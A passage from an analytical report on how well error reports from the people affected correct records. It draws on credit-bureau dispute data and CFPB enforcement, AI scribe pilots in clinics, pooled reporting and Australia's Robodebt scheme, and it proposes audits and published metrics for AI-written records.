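The bottom row may matter most. If 5% of the 200 million adults with credit files had errors that serious, that would be about 10 million people. Only one participant in 250 had a score change of more than 100 points.

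About four in five people who filed a dispute got some change to a report. This overstates how often they were right, because many large furnishers automatically send the latest balance whenever they receive a dispute, whether or not the old entry was wrong. Some people who got no change may still have been right.

The 20% figure is best read as an upper limit on what a scheme without help would achieve. Participants looked at their reports from all three bureaus, whereas many people see one or none, and had someone explain the entries and urge them to act. The study had no comparison group who checked alone, so it cannot show how much the help added. Other figures suggest that far fewer people get corrections in ordinary use. The CFPB estimated that at most 44 million people a year, roughly one adult in five, obtained their credit file in 2010 and 2011, and fewer if some got copies in more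 than one way. If these people had won corrections at the same rate as the FTC's participants, about 4% of adults with files would have won one each year (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). Only between 1.3% and 3.9% of people with active credit disputed anything in 2011, including those whose disputes failed.

However, the true figure could be higher than 20%, because participants could report only the errors they noticed and had little reason to point out that a late payment was missing. Nobody compared the errors they reported with an independent list, so the study does not measure what share of the errors they found.

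Three years later the FTC reported on 121 participants who still had at least one unresolved dispute. Of these, 37 now accepted that the original information was correct. The other 84 still thought at least some of it was wrong, but 42 of them planned to give up, 38 planned to continue and four had not decided. These people had already received more help than most. A record holder that counts only active disputes would see the count fall as people gave up, and could mistake this for better accuracy.

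Removed entries seldom came back in the FTC's study, which found negative information reappearing in two cases, about 1% of the participants whose reports had changed. The study was small, though, and the CFPB alleges that Experian regularly lets deleted accounts return when a new company takes over a debt and reports it again. A clinic faces the same problem when an outside letter that repeats a corrected error is added to the chart.

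An industry-funded study from 2011, by Michael Turner, Robin Varghese and Patrick Walker, used similar methods and found somewhat fewer errors. The FTC argued that differences in the industry study's method had probably reduced the number of disputes. *Disputes on Consumer Credit Reports*, a CFPB study (Sandler 2021), cites a Consumer Reports survey in which 11% of people found errors in their account information. Sandler thinks this figure is probably too low because the sample over-represented groups who tend to have fewer errors. All three estimates imply that errors are common enough to justify checking.

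### Who checks and who disputes

Most people who see their credit file do so through a service that sells access. Of the 44 million copies in the CFPB's estimate, about 26 million came through credit-monitoring services and 15.9 million through the free annual scheme. Only about a million came directly from the bureaus after people were notified that a lender had refused them credit or charged them more because of a report. People receive these notices when an error is costing them money, so the notices may lead to a larger share of disputes than of copies.

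Sandler's data provide some support for this. He looked at accounts opened between 2012 and 2019 in a sample of about five million anonymised credit records. Furnishers must flag accounts that are in dispute. The table shows the percentage of accounts that were ever flagged as disputed, by the makeup of the neighbourhood where the borrower lived.

| Majority group in the neighbourhood | Auto loans | Student loans | Credit cards | Store cards |
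|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Black | 2.8 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 1.4 |
| Hispanic | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Asian | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.6 |

People who disputed an account also tended to be younger and to have lower credit scores. Sandler suggests that people with low scores may have more errors in their files, or may check more often because lenders that turn them down have to send them a notice. Low scores explain part of the difference between neighbourhoods. The gap between Black and white neighbourhoods shrank but did not disappear after he held age, credit score and local income constant.

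A neighbourhood's majority racial group is only a rough guide to the race of any one borrower. The flags miss disputes that the furnisher resolved between two quarterly snapshots, and they do not show who was right in a dispute.

The pattern is nearly the reverse of the one in medicine, where Black patients were less likely than white patients to report a mistake they had found. This is probably partly because people disputing a loan don't have to see the furnisher again in person, as patients do with their doctors. The notice of refusal may also help, because people learn from it that the record has harmed them and what they can do about it. An organisation that uses AI-written records to make decisions could send a similar notice, for example when it turns somebody away because of a summary of their history.

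Disputes tend to come late. Disputed auto loans had been on the person's report for an average of 856 days before the dispute flag appeared, and disputed student loans for 1,026 days. At least a third of the disputed auto loans, student loans and store cards were already overdue when the dispute began, compared with a fifth of disputed credit cards.

Sandler's data do not clearly show how the disputes ended. Within four years of the dispute, more than 40% of the auto loans had closed with the flag still on them, but many borrowers had paid off the loan on schedule. About 40% of the disputed student loans disappeared from the reports, including 13% in the quarter after the dispute. Undisputed student loans also often disappear when they move between companies, and disputed ones were only about 30% more likely to disappear. Many credit cards stayed open after the flag was removed, perhaps because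 the cardholder had disputed a single charge. Credit scores rose slightly on average after a dispute, by 6 points for auto loans and 13 for student loans, but they fell by 30 points or more for a tenth of people.

### Deadlines and penalties

The 30-day deadline works partly because, if the furnisher misses it, the bureau has to delete the entry or change it as the person asked. The 2012 paper gives industry figures on how disputes ended in three periods.

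| Result | 2002 | 2004 | About 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furnisher changed the entry | 27% | 54% | 61% |
| Furnisher confirmed the entry | 46% | 22% | 22% |
| Furnisher deleted the entry | 10.5% | 18% | 13.5% |
| Bureau deleted or changed the entry because the furnisher did not reply | 16% | 6% | 4% |

Furnishers became much better at replying on time. The table cannot show whether their replies became more accurate, because a changed entry may only have an updated balance. A strict deadline can encourage furnishers to do a quick check as easily as a careful investigation.

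American medical privacy law also sets a deadline for clinics to act on amendment requests, but a clinic that misses it does not have to delete the entry. Automatically deleting a disputed allergy would be dangerous. Automatic deletion would make more sense for an accusation that matters little to treatment, or a statement nobody can support. A clinic could mark such an entry as unverified once the deadline passes, so other readers know not to rely on it.

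The evidence that penalties improve investigations comes from complaints to the CFPB. People who are unhappy with a bureau's answer can complain to the agency, which forwards the complaint to the bureau and records the response. In 2021 the three bureaus mostly gave administrative replies that did not address the substance of the complaints. The CFPB criticised them in a 2022 report. Over the next few years, according to ProPublica, the share of complaints ending in relief, such as a change to the credit report, rose to about ten times its 2020 level.

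That pressure weakened in 2025. Russell Vought, a White House official, became the CFPB's acting director in February and soon ordered a stop to nearly all its work. The CFPB (2025) reported closing 76% of its supervisory actions, nearly 1,500. It also dropped six enforcement cases about credit reporting, according to *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), a review by the law firm Goodwin. ProPublica found that the share of complaints ending in relief at Experian fell from nearly 20% in 2024 to less than 1% in 2025. At TransUnion it fell by about half between the summer and October. Equifax, which had settled with the CFPB days before the change of administration, had no similar drop. In the settlement, Equifax agreed to pay $15 million, stop relying on faulty information from creditors, and stop automatically dismissing repeat disputes. The terms last five years.

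The contrast suggests that Equifax kept correcting records because it was still under a binding order. This is weak evidence, because there are only three companies and the categories are unreliable. In June 2026 the CFPB said that the bureaus had been using different definitions of relief, and reported that complaints ending in non-monetary relief at the three bureaus rose from 1.3 million in 2024 to 2.1 million in 2025. Both sets of figures can be right, because the number of complaints grew so fast. If Experian gave relief in under 1% of cases, nearly all of the 2.1 million must have come from the other two. Part of Experian's fall could be a change in how it labels its replies, but the published data are not enough to tell. Experian did not answer ProPublica's specific questions about the fall. Four Democratic senators wrote to the bureaus about it and asked for answers by 14 May 2026,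 according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Duckworth, Kim, Blunt Rochester Press Credit Reporting Companies on Abandoning Consumers*.

The CFPB has continued the lawsuit it filed against Experian on 7 January 2025, in which it accuses the company of failing to investigate disputes properly. Experian calls the case completely without merit. The CFPB's official case page, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, records that a judge dismissed an amended version in August 2025 because of a problem with time limits, but let the agency try again. In October the judge refused to dismiss the new version. The two sides were still gathering evidence in July 2026, and there seems to have been no judgment or settlement by December. The courts have not yet decided whether the kind of check that failed Pruitt is legal on the scale alleged.

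People can also sue the bureaus, as Sheppard did. Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High* reports that federal consumer-protection lawsuits reached a ten-year high in 2025, partly because of disputes over credit reporting. In a lawsuit, someone outside the industry makes the decision, but few people will spend the time and money to sue over an error in a clinical note or a social worker's summary.

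### Mass disputes and AI-written ones

The bureaus' main defence is that many disputes contest real debts. Credit repair companies charge people to challenge negative entries on their reports, and some promise to remove accurate ones. This can work because, under the 30-day rule, an accurate entry disappears if the furnisher fails to respond in time. In 2012, one bureau told the CFPB that about 16% of the disputes it received repeated ones the furnisher had recently answered.

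Complaints to the CFPB have since grown from about 352,400 in 2019 to 6.6 million in 2025. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counted 5.8 million complaints about credit or consumer reporting, including 5.1 million about the three big bureaus. The number of people was smaller, since one person can complain about up to four companies at once. Complaints are also not the same as disputes. The agency blames credit repair firms and social-media influencers who tell followers to complain. It also says that large language models and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) have complicated the problem.

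Writing a plausible dispute now takes almost no effort. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that the credit bureaus' software rejects batches of disputes that share phrases and sentences, and that the bureaus have to decide what to do when people write theirs with ChatGPT. Rejecting disputes for shared wording works badly, because a dishonest firm can tell a chatbot to word 10,000 letters differently, and two honest people who ask the same chatbot for help may send letters that look alike.

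The bureaus also use a good deal of automation. In 2021, TransUnion had 171 employees responding to disputes that covered 38 million items. If they had handled every item by hand over 250 eight-hour working days, they would have had about half a minute for each. The company says it has hired more since, but gives no number. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) found that the bureaus had sent some nearly identical replies more than 1,000 times each. Identical replies are reasonable when people raise the same groundless point, but not when each person has sent different documents.

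Consumer advocates object that the bureaus' methods for spotting abuse also reject genuine disputes, though they do not deny that abuse exists. ProPublica reports that the CFPB and a House subcommittee found that the systems for detecting third parties were too broad and dismissed legitimate concerns. People may lawfully have someone else complain for them if that person has permission and discloses the arrangement. Sheppard got the postcard even though, as far as ProPublica's account shows, she was not using a credit repair firm.

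Both sides can have a point. Suppose a bureau receives 1,000 disputes, of which 700 contest accurate debts and 300 contest real errors. Its filter rejects 90% of the first group and 20% of the second. Investigators then examine 310 disputes instead of 1,000, and 240 of those involve real errors. The bureau can truthfully say that more than 90% of the disputes it rejected were baseless (630 of 690). But it has also refused 60 people with real errors without investigating their disputes.

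In February 2026 the CFPB began warning people not to complain to it about a credit report unless they had already disputed the entry with the credit bureau, according to the National Consumer Law Center. The warning followed lobbying by the bureaus' trade group, which also wanted the agency to limit complaints per phone number, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*. In June the agency said it had added two-factor login and might create more ways for bureaus to return complaints unanswered. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center replied, in a statement published by Americans for Financial Reform, that the law that created the CFPB does not require people to go to the bureaus first.

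The rule also depends on knowing who has already filed a dispute, and the bureaus' records of this are unreliable. In about 90% of the relevant complaints since 2020, people said they had tried to fix the problem with the bureau first. Between 2024 and mid-2025, Experian confirmed an earlier dispute in about 90% or more of its cases, but Equifax did so in about 37% and TransUnion in about 30%. The companies are probably counting differently, or some are failing to find earlier disputes in their systems, because people are unlikely to be truthful about Experian and lie about the other two. If the CFPB lets bureaus return complaints for lack of a previous dispute, some people will have complaints returned even though they disputed first, because their bureau keeps poor records.

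The handling of disputes has also become harder for outsiders to check. In August 2026 the CFPB said it would stop publishing complaints in people's own words, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*. These accounts had let journalists and researchers see patterns that a company's categories might hide, such as many people describing the same ignored document.

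Clinics and councils have not yet faced mass disputes over AI-written records, and most have some protection against them. Patients who report errors through a portal have already logged in, and few firms can profit from changing details such as a patient's smoking status. The risk could be greater for records that affect compensation claims, insurance or custody of children. Chatbots will also make it easier for ordinary patients to send long, well-written objections to every line of a note.

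A record holder should therefore sort disputes by their claims and supporting evidence, not their wording. It should ask for proof of identity early, instead of rejecting people later for seeming suspicious, and give a specific reason for each refusal so that the person can supply what is missing. It should treat a repeated dispute as new if it includes a new document. The record holder can estimate how many real errors its filter discards by fully investigating a random sample of the rejected disputes, say 100 a month, and can publish how many turned out to be right.

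## Judging whether subject review works as oversight

A record holder can handle every dispute well and still leave most of its errors in place. To judge a scheme as a whole, it has to multiply the success rates of all the steps, each as a share of what passed the step before:

share corrected = told × read × noticed × reported × upheld × corrected

"Upheld" is the share of real, reported errors that the record holder accepts, which differs from precision. A clinic that accepts only complaints backed by a recording would have near-perfect precision but might reject most of the real errors people report.

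No factor can be greater than 1, so the product can never exceed the smallest factor. If people report only 20% of the errors they notice, the scheme cannot correct more than 20% of errors. The same improvement also has a larger effect at a weaker step. Raising the share who read from 80% to 90% increases corrections by an eighth, while raising the share who report from 20% to 30% increases them by half.

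### The Boston pilot as a worked example

The Boston pilot, which put a feedback form under doctors' notes, has published figures for several of these steps. Multiplying them gives the number of safety concerns that clinicians confirmed:

6,225 × 0.44 × 1/12 × 0.23 × 0.64 ≈ 34

The factors are the share of patients who read a note, the share of readers who used the form, the share of reports that raised a safety concern, and the share of concerns that clinicians judged definite or possible. In the pilot at Davis, 5.3% of AI drafts had a potentially serious error. If roughly the same rate applied here, about 330 of the 6,225 notes would have had such an error, and about one in ten of those errors would have been found.

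The inputs need correcting. The OpenNotes press release described the 6,225 as patient visits, but Bell and colleagues counted 6,225 patients. *The OpenNotes Patient Feedback Tool* (Gerard, Walker and colleagues, 2017), a poster by the same team, gives 10,039 visits, which would produce about 532 notes with a serious error. Some patients also sent more than one report, so the 260 reports are a better starting point than one in 12 readers. They yield about 38 confirmed concerns (260 × 0.23 × 0.64), or 7% of the 532. Only 57% of the cases that staff confirmed with the patient led to a change, so the pilot corrected at most about 22 of the 38, or 4% of the 532.

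Even the corrected sum combines notes that the Boston doctors wrote themselves with a Davis figure for unedited AI drafts. If doctors had removed half of the serious errors before signing, 266 would have remained, and the 38 concerns would be 14% of them. But the Boston concerns include minor and possible problems. About a third of the Davis drafts had some problem, minor or serious. The same rate in Boston would mean roughly 3,200 faulty notes, and 38 is only about 1% of those. The pilot's form therefore revealed somewhere between 1% and 14% of errors, depending mostly on which errors one counts.

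Gerard and colleagues compared the form with the clinic's own incident reporting system and found that patients still raised safety concerns more often than clinicians did, at 0.6% of visits compared with 0.12%.

Published reading and reporting rates suggest how much better a scheme could do. *In the digital world of the EMR, Open Notes change everything* reports reading rates of 47% to 92% across the early open-notes systems. In Lam's survey, 17% of readers thought they had found a mistake, and about half of those with a serious one contacted their provider. If half of the 17% had used the Boston form, 8.5% of readers would have reported a concern, instead of 1.9%.

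| Scenario | Patients who read | Readers who report a concern | Confirmed concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the pilot | 44% | 1.9% | 34 |
| Better reading | 92% | 1.9% | 70 |
| Better reporting | 44% | 8.5% | 149 |
| Both | 92% | 8.5% | 312 |

Better reporting would help more than getting more people to read their records, because reading could only about double while reporting could more than quadruple. The 312 concerns would include minor mistakes. In Lam's survey, people called 44% of their mistakes serious, which would leave about 136 serious ones, or a quarter of the 532. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that clinicians would confirm the same share of reports from people who currently keep quiet, and that the 17% found their mistakes in a single year's notes.

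### Repairing a record and finding a faulty system

A scheme that finds one in ten serious errors does not help the patients affected by the other nine. But it may reveal that the software is faulty, because a fault repeats across records and only some of the people it affects need to report it.

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, contrast the CFPB, which forwards complaints one by one, with the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), run by two US health agencies. VAERS collects reports of illness after vaccination, and staff look for problems that appear more often than expected. A single report proves very little, and nobody treats it as a case to settle. The CFPB also used complaints to criticise the credit bureaus collectively in 2022, so the contrast is slightly overstated. But most complaint schemes resemble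 the CFPB's, and clinics would have to do extra work to learn from patterns.

Suppose a clinic produces 20,000 notes a year, and an update makes its AI scribe invent a physical examination in 1% of them, or 200 notes. If one in 20 affected patients reports the error, that adds ten reports. The clinic normally gets four reports a year of invented examinations from other causes, so it should now expect 14.

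The number of reports varies by chance, so the clinic needs a threshold. Under the Poisson distribution, which is the standard model for counts of rare, independent events, a clinic that expects four reports a year would receive ten or more in less than 1% of years. With the fault, it would receive ten or more in 89% of years. Ten reports are therefore enough to justify an investigation, even though 95% of the affected patients said nothing.

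This works only if staff sort the reports into specific categories. If they file everything under "inaccurate note", a category that might normally receive 20 reports a year, the ten extra reports are easy to mistake for chance. The clinic would then need about three years of notes, and a threshold of about 80 reports, to be equally sure. A small practice with 2,000 notes a year would expect only one extra report, which no analysis could distinguish from chance.

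Small record holders therefore have to pool their reports with others that use the same product. Dai, Raji and colleagues discuss who might run such a pool. A supplier knows when it changed the software and can fix it, but may prefer to ignore the findings. An outside body can apply legal or public pressure, but sees only what people put in their reports. A hospital cannot change the product, but can threaten to stop buying it. For AI scribes, it seems best for hospitals to send their reports to both the supplier and a regulator, with the software version and date attached.

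Pooled reports can also mislead. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, analysed what doctors at a large Californian health system wrote about their scribe's notes. Only 55 of 470 doctors left comments, which covered 0.93% of 50,123 visits. About a sixth of the safety-related comments concerned sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist commented often. The scribe might be poor at sleep medicine, or that doctor might be diligent about reporting errors. A record holder should count how many people report a problem as well as how many reports it receives.

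### Faults that fall on people who seldom report

Suppose that all 200 invented examinations are in the notes of patients who used an interpreter, and that one in 100 of these patients reports the problem instead of one in 20. The clinic would then expect two extra reports, making six in all, and would reach its threshold of ten in only 8% of years. It would probably miss the fault, even though the fault is as common as before.

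One remedy is to compare groups. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test of whether a group's share of the reports is much larger than its share of the people the system deals with. The paper tries the test on past VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The test took the reports in the order they arrived and looked for a group with at least twice its expected share. It flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 69 reports, depending on the version, which would have meant an alarm between late February and late March 2021. However, the researchers already knew to look at myocarditis, and a real monitoring team would have had to suspect it first.

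The test also depends on how readily each group reports. Their model implies that:

over-representation in reports = relative risk × relative readiness to report

If no group reports its problems more than 25% more readily than average, a group with 1.75 times its expected share of reports must have at least 1.4 times the average risk (1.75 ÷ 1.25). This calculation allows for groups that report more readily than average, but it can miss high risk in groups that underreport. A group with three times the average number of errors that reports them a quarter as readily as average would have 0.75 times its expected share of reports (3 × 1/4), so it would appear to have below-average risk.

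The clinic has to check that group's notes for errors itself or ask the group's members directly, for instance by having an interpreter telephone a sample of them, because more reports from the same people won't solve the problem.

### Oversight by complaint and by inspection

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz (1984) tried to explain why the US Congress seemed to neglect its supervision of federal agencies. They distinguished "police patrols", in which Congress inspects a sample of an agency's work, from "fire alarms", in which it gives citizens and interest groups the means to examine decisions, complain and seek a remedy. They argued that legislators had good reasons to prefer fire alarms. Patrols take up time on decisions that bother nobody, and they miss most violations because they cover only a sample. Complaints lead legislators to the violations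 that people care about, and the people who complain put in much of the time and money required.

Subject review is a form of fire-alarm oversight, which relies on affected people to report problems, whereas a clinic that audits 1% of its notes is using patrol oversight. The argument about cost applies well here, since patients read their notes for free. The argument about quality applies less well, because it assumes that injured people know about the injury. A company knows when it has lost a licence, but a patient whose note omits their weight loss may never find out.

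McCubbins and Schwartz recognised that fire alarms could favour well-organised interests, but they thought that even disadvantaged groups often had spokespeople by the time they wrote. Patients with errors in their notes rarely have a spokesperson. In a later paper, *Learning from Oversight* (1994), Arthur Lupia and McCubbins showed that legislators learn from an alarm only if they have a reason to believe the person who raises it, for example because that person would be penalised for lying or because the legislators can check the claim. For AI-written records, a recording of the conversation makes the claim easy to check.

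The case for fire-alarm oversight, which relies on affected people to report problems, also rested on the expense of inspection, which AI may reduce. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that an AI system built to audit other systems could in theory examine every case instead of a sample, and that without such audits there is often no review.

### Subject review beside other checks

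*Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance on AI scribes, finds that the documents agree most clearly on having clinicians verify notes, but differ on what this check should catch. In principle, sign-off covers every note, but it takes a lot of time. In a simulation reported in *For the record*, editing a draft took a mean of 4.5 minutes, which would come to 1,500 hours a year for the clinic with 20,000 notes.

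The main weakness of having someone check a draft is that the draft influences their judgment. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and the least experienced readers' from 79.7% to 19.8%. A doctor reviewing a fluent draft is in a similar position, though the size of the effect may differ for AI scribes because the radiologists were reading images rather than consultation notes and 12 of the 40 test suggestions were wrong.

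Random audits don't depend on who chooses to report errors, because every note has the same chance of selection. They are also the only one of these checks that directly measures the error rate. In the Davis pilot, entering a rating took doctors a median of 38 seconds, not counting time spent reading the note, yet most doctors rated fewer notes than the team had asked for. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* also had clinicians audit their own notes. An auditor with the recording would not have to rely on memory.

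Small audits give imprecise results. If 5% of notes contain a serious error, an audit of 200 notes will usually find between four and 16 of them. The same audit has an 87% chance of including at least one of the invented examinations that affect 1% of notes, but it would typically include only two, and auditors may not recognise a fault from two isolated mistakes.

Automated checks can cover every note that has a transcript. Fox and colleagues tested AI models on notes in which they had removed, added or altered one fact. When they told a model to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, it flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete notes. A slower version that checked each fact separately flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete notes.

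If 18% of the clinic's 20,000 notes had omissions, as at Davis, the quicker method would flag about 1,330 of those notes and about 1,020 complete ones. That means 57% of its flags would be right, below the two-thirds of patients' reports that professionals upheld. The researchers also found that settings chosen on their test notes did not carry over to commercial scribes' notes, so each clinic would have to recalibrate the check. An automated check relies on the transcript, so it cannot catch a mishearing or an interpreter's mistake, which a patient might notice.

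Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated a similar approach for the American programme that helps poor households buy food. Sending staff to cases that a statistical model rated risky cost about seven times as much as also using AI to flag specific discrepancies. This result depends on his assumptions that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in the documents, that 80% of its flags would be right, and that staff could check a flag in five minutes. He also assumed that the AI could not detect income from a job the applicant had never mentioned, since this leaves no trace in the file. In that case the applicant knows about the error but has no reason to report it.

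The table applies these figures to the clinic with 20,000 notes. It assumes that patients send reports at the Boston rate, that each report takes staff half an hour, and that auditing a note takes 15 minutes.

| Check | Notes it covers | Staff time per year | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician sign-off | All, if clinicians read them | 1,500 hours | Plausible errors, and details the clinician has forgotten |
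| Subject review | Those that people open | 260 hours | Technical findings, errors that benefit the subject, people who seldom report |
| Random audit with recordings | 200 notes | 50 hours | Rare faults, and events that left no sound |
| Automated check for omissions | All with a transcript | 195 hours to check flags | Mishearings, interpreters' mistakes, most omissions |

The checks are worth combining because they miss different errors. Gaube and colleagues distinguish oversight that corrects single outputs as they appear from oversight that looks for problems across many outputs and redesigns the system. Sign-off is the first kind, and audits are mainly the second. Subject review can do both, but only if someone corrects the individual notes and also pools the reports.

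### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began as a pilot in 2015 and expanded in 2016, used simple arithmetic, not AI, to decide whether people had received too much in benefits. It relied on those people as the main check on its results.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. The tax office's records showed only that she had earned A$26,000 that year. Unless she supplied better information, the software divided the total by 26, assumed that she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she was on benefits, and calculated a debt.

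To disprove it, she had to find payslips or bank statements, sometimes from more than five years earlier. The government could demand records from employers, and staff had previously done so to investigate discrepancies, but under Robodebt it largely left this work to the recipients. Some people could not reply because their letters went to old addresses. The early letters also left out the telephone number of the team that could help.

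Almost every factor in the product was therefore low. A failed step also did more harm than in an ordinary scheme, because when a person didn't answer a letter, the department averaged their income and created a false debt.

People did raise the alarm, but each successful challenge corrected only that person's record and left the system unchanged. From early 2017, volunteers collected hundreds of accounts on a website called #NotMyDebt, in effect a pooled reporting scheme run by the subjects. That year, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and kept using the method on everybody else. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other people could not easily rely on them. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, which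 left the court with nothing to decide. This is a clear example of a strategic concession, which Pi and colleagues list among the ways institutions respond to challenges.

Deanna Amato challenged her debt in court, and in November 2019 the government conceded that the debt had no lawful basis. A federal judge who approved a class action settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

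The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an official inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging would be unlawful unless the legislation changed, but the proposal put to the cabinet omitted this warning. The commission criticised the scheme for putting the burden of proof on recipients, and it heard from the families of young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

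There were many complaints and most were right, so a low reporting rate does not explain why the scheme lasted so long. Nobody who received the complaints was required to stop using averaging once enough of them proved justified. A record holder that relies on subject review should therefore set in advance the number of upheld reports that will make it suspend a system, and give that decision to someone who does not run the system. It should also never treat silence as proof that an adverse entry is true.

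### What an operator should publish

People can contest a record only if they know how the organisation produced it. *From Weapons to Events* (2026), a study of AI tools that analyse police body-camera footage, argues that contesting an AI-generated claim requires knowing that AI generated it, which footage it relies on, the model version and output log, and the error rates for those conditions. Robodebt's letters did not explain the averaging, and recipients had no error rate to cite. An organisation with AI-written records should give the first three to the person concerned on request, and publish the error rates with the following measures every year:

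- **Reach.** The share of subjects it told about their record, and the shares who opened it and sent a report, broken down by age, language and use of an interpreter.
- **Reports.** The number per 1,000 records, the shares it upheld and corrected, and the median time to correction. The definitions should stay the same from year to year, or the figures will become as hard to compare as the credit bureaus' figures on relief.
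- **Rejected reports.** The share that turned out to be right on independent reinvestigation.
- **Planted-error tests.** The share of known errors that volunteers noticed in copies of their records, with separate figures for omissions, fabrications and altered details.
- **Faults found by pooling.** The software version, the number of people who reported each fault, and how long the organisation took to fix it, including in records that nobody had disputed.
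- **Undisputed records.** The error rate in a random sample of records about which nobody complained.

With the last measure, the clinic can estimate the share of serious errors corrected without knowing every factor in the product. Suppose subjects dispute 200 of the clinic's 20,000 notes, and the clinic corrects serious errors in 120 of them. An auditor checks 400 of the undisputed notes against the recordings and finds serious errors in 12, or 3%. At that rate, the 19,800 undisputed notes contain about 594 with serious errors, so subject review has corrected 120 out of 714, or 17%. With only 12 errors in the sample, the true share could plausibly be from 11% to 32%. The clinic could narrow the range by auditing more notes, and should audit extra notes from groups that rarely report errors.

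The operator should also publish the auditor's instructions, because the audit by Fox and colleagues showed that the error count depends heavily on how strict the instructions are. A clinic that quietly made its instructions stricter could report far fewer errors the next year without improving its notes.
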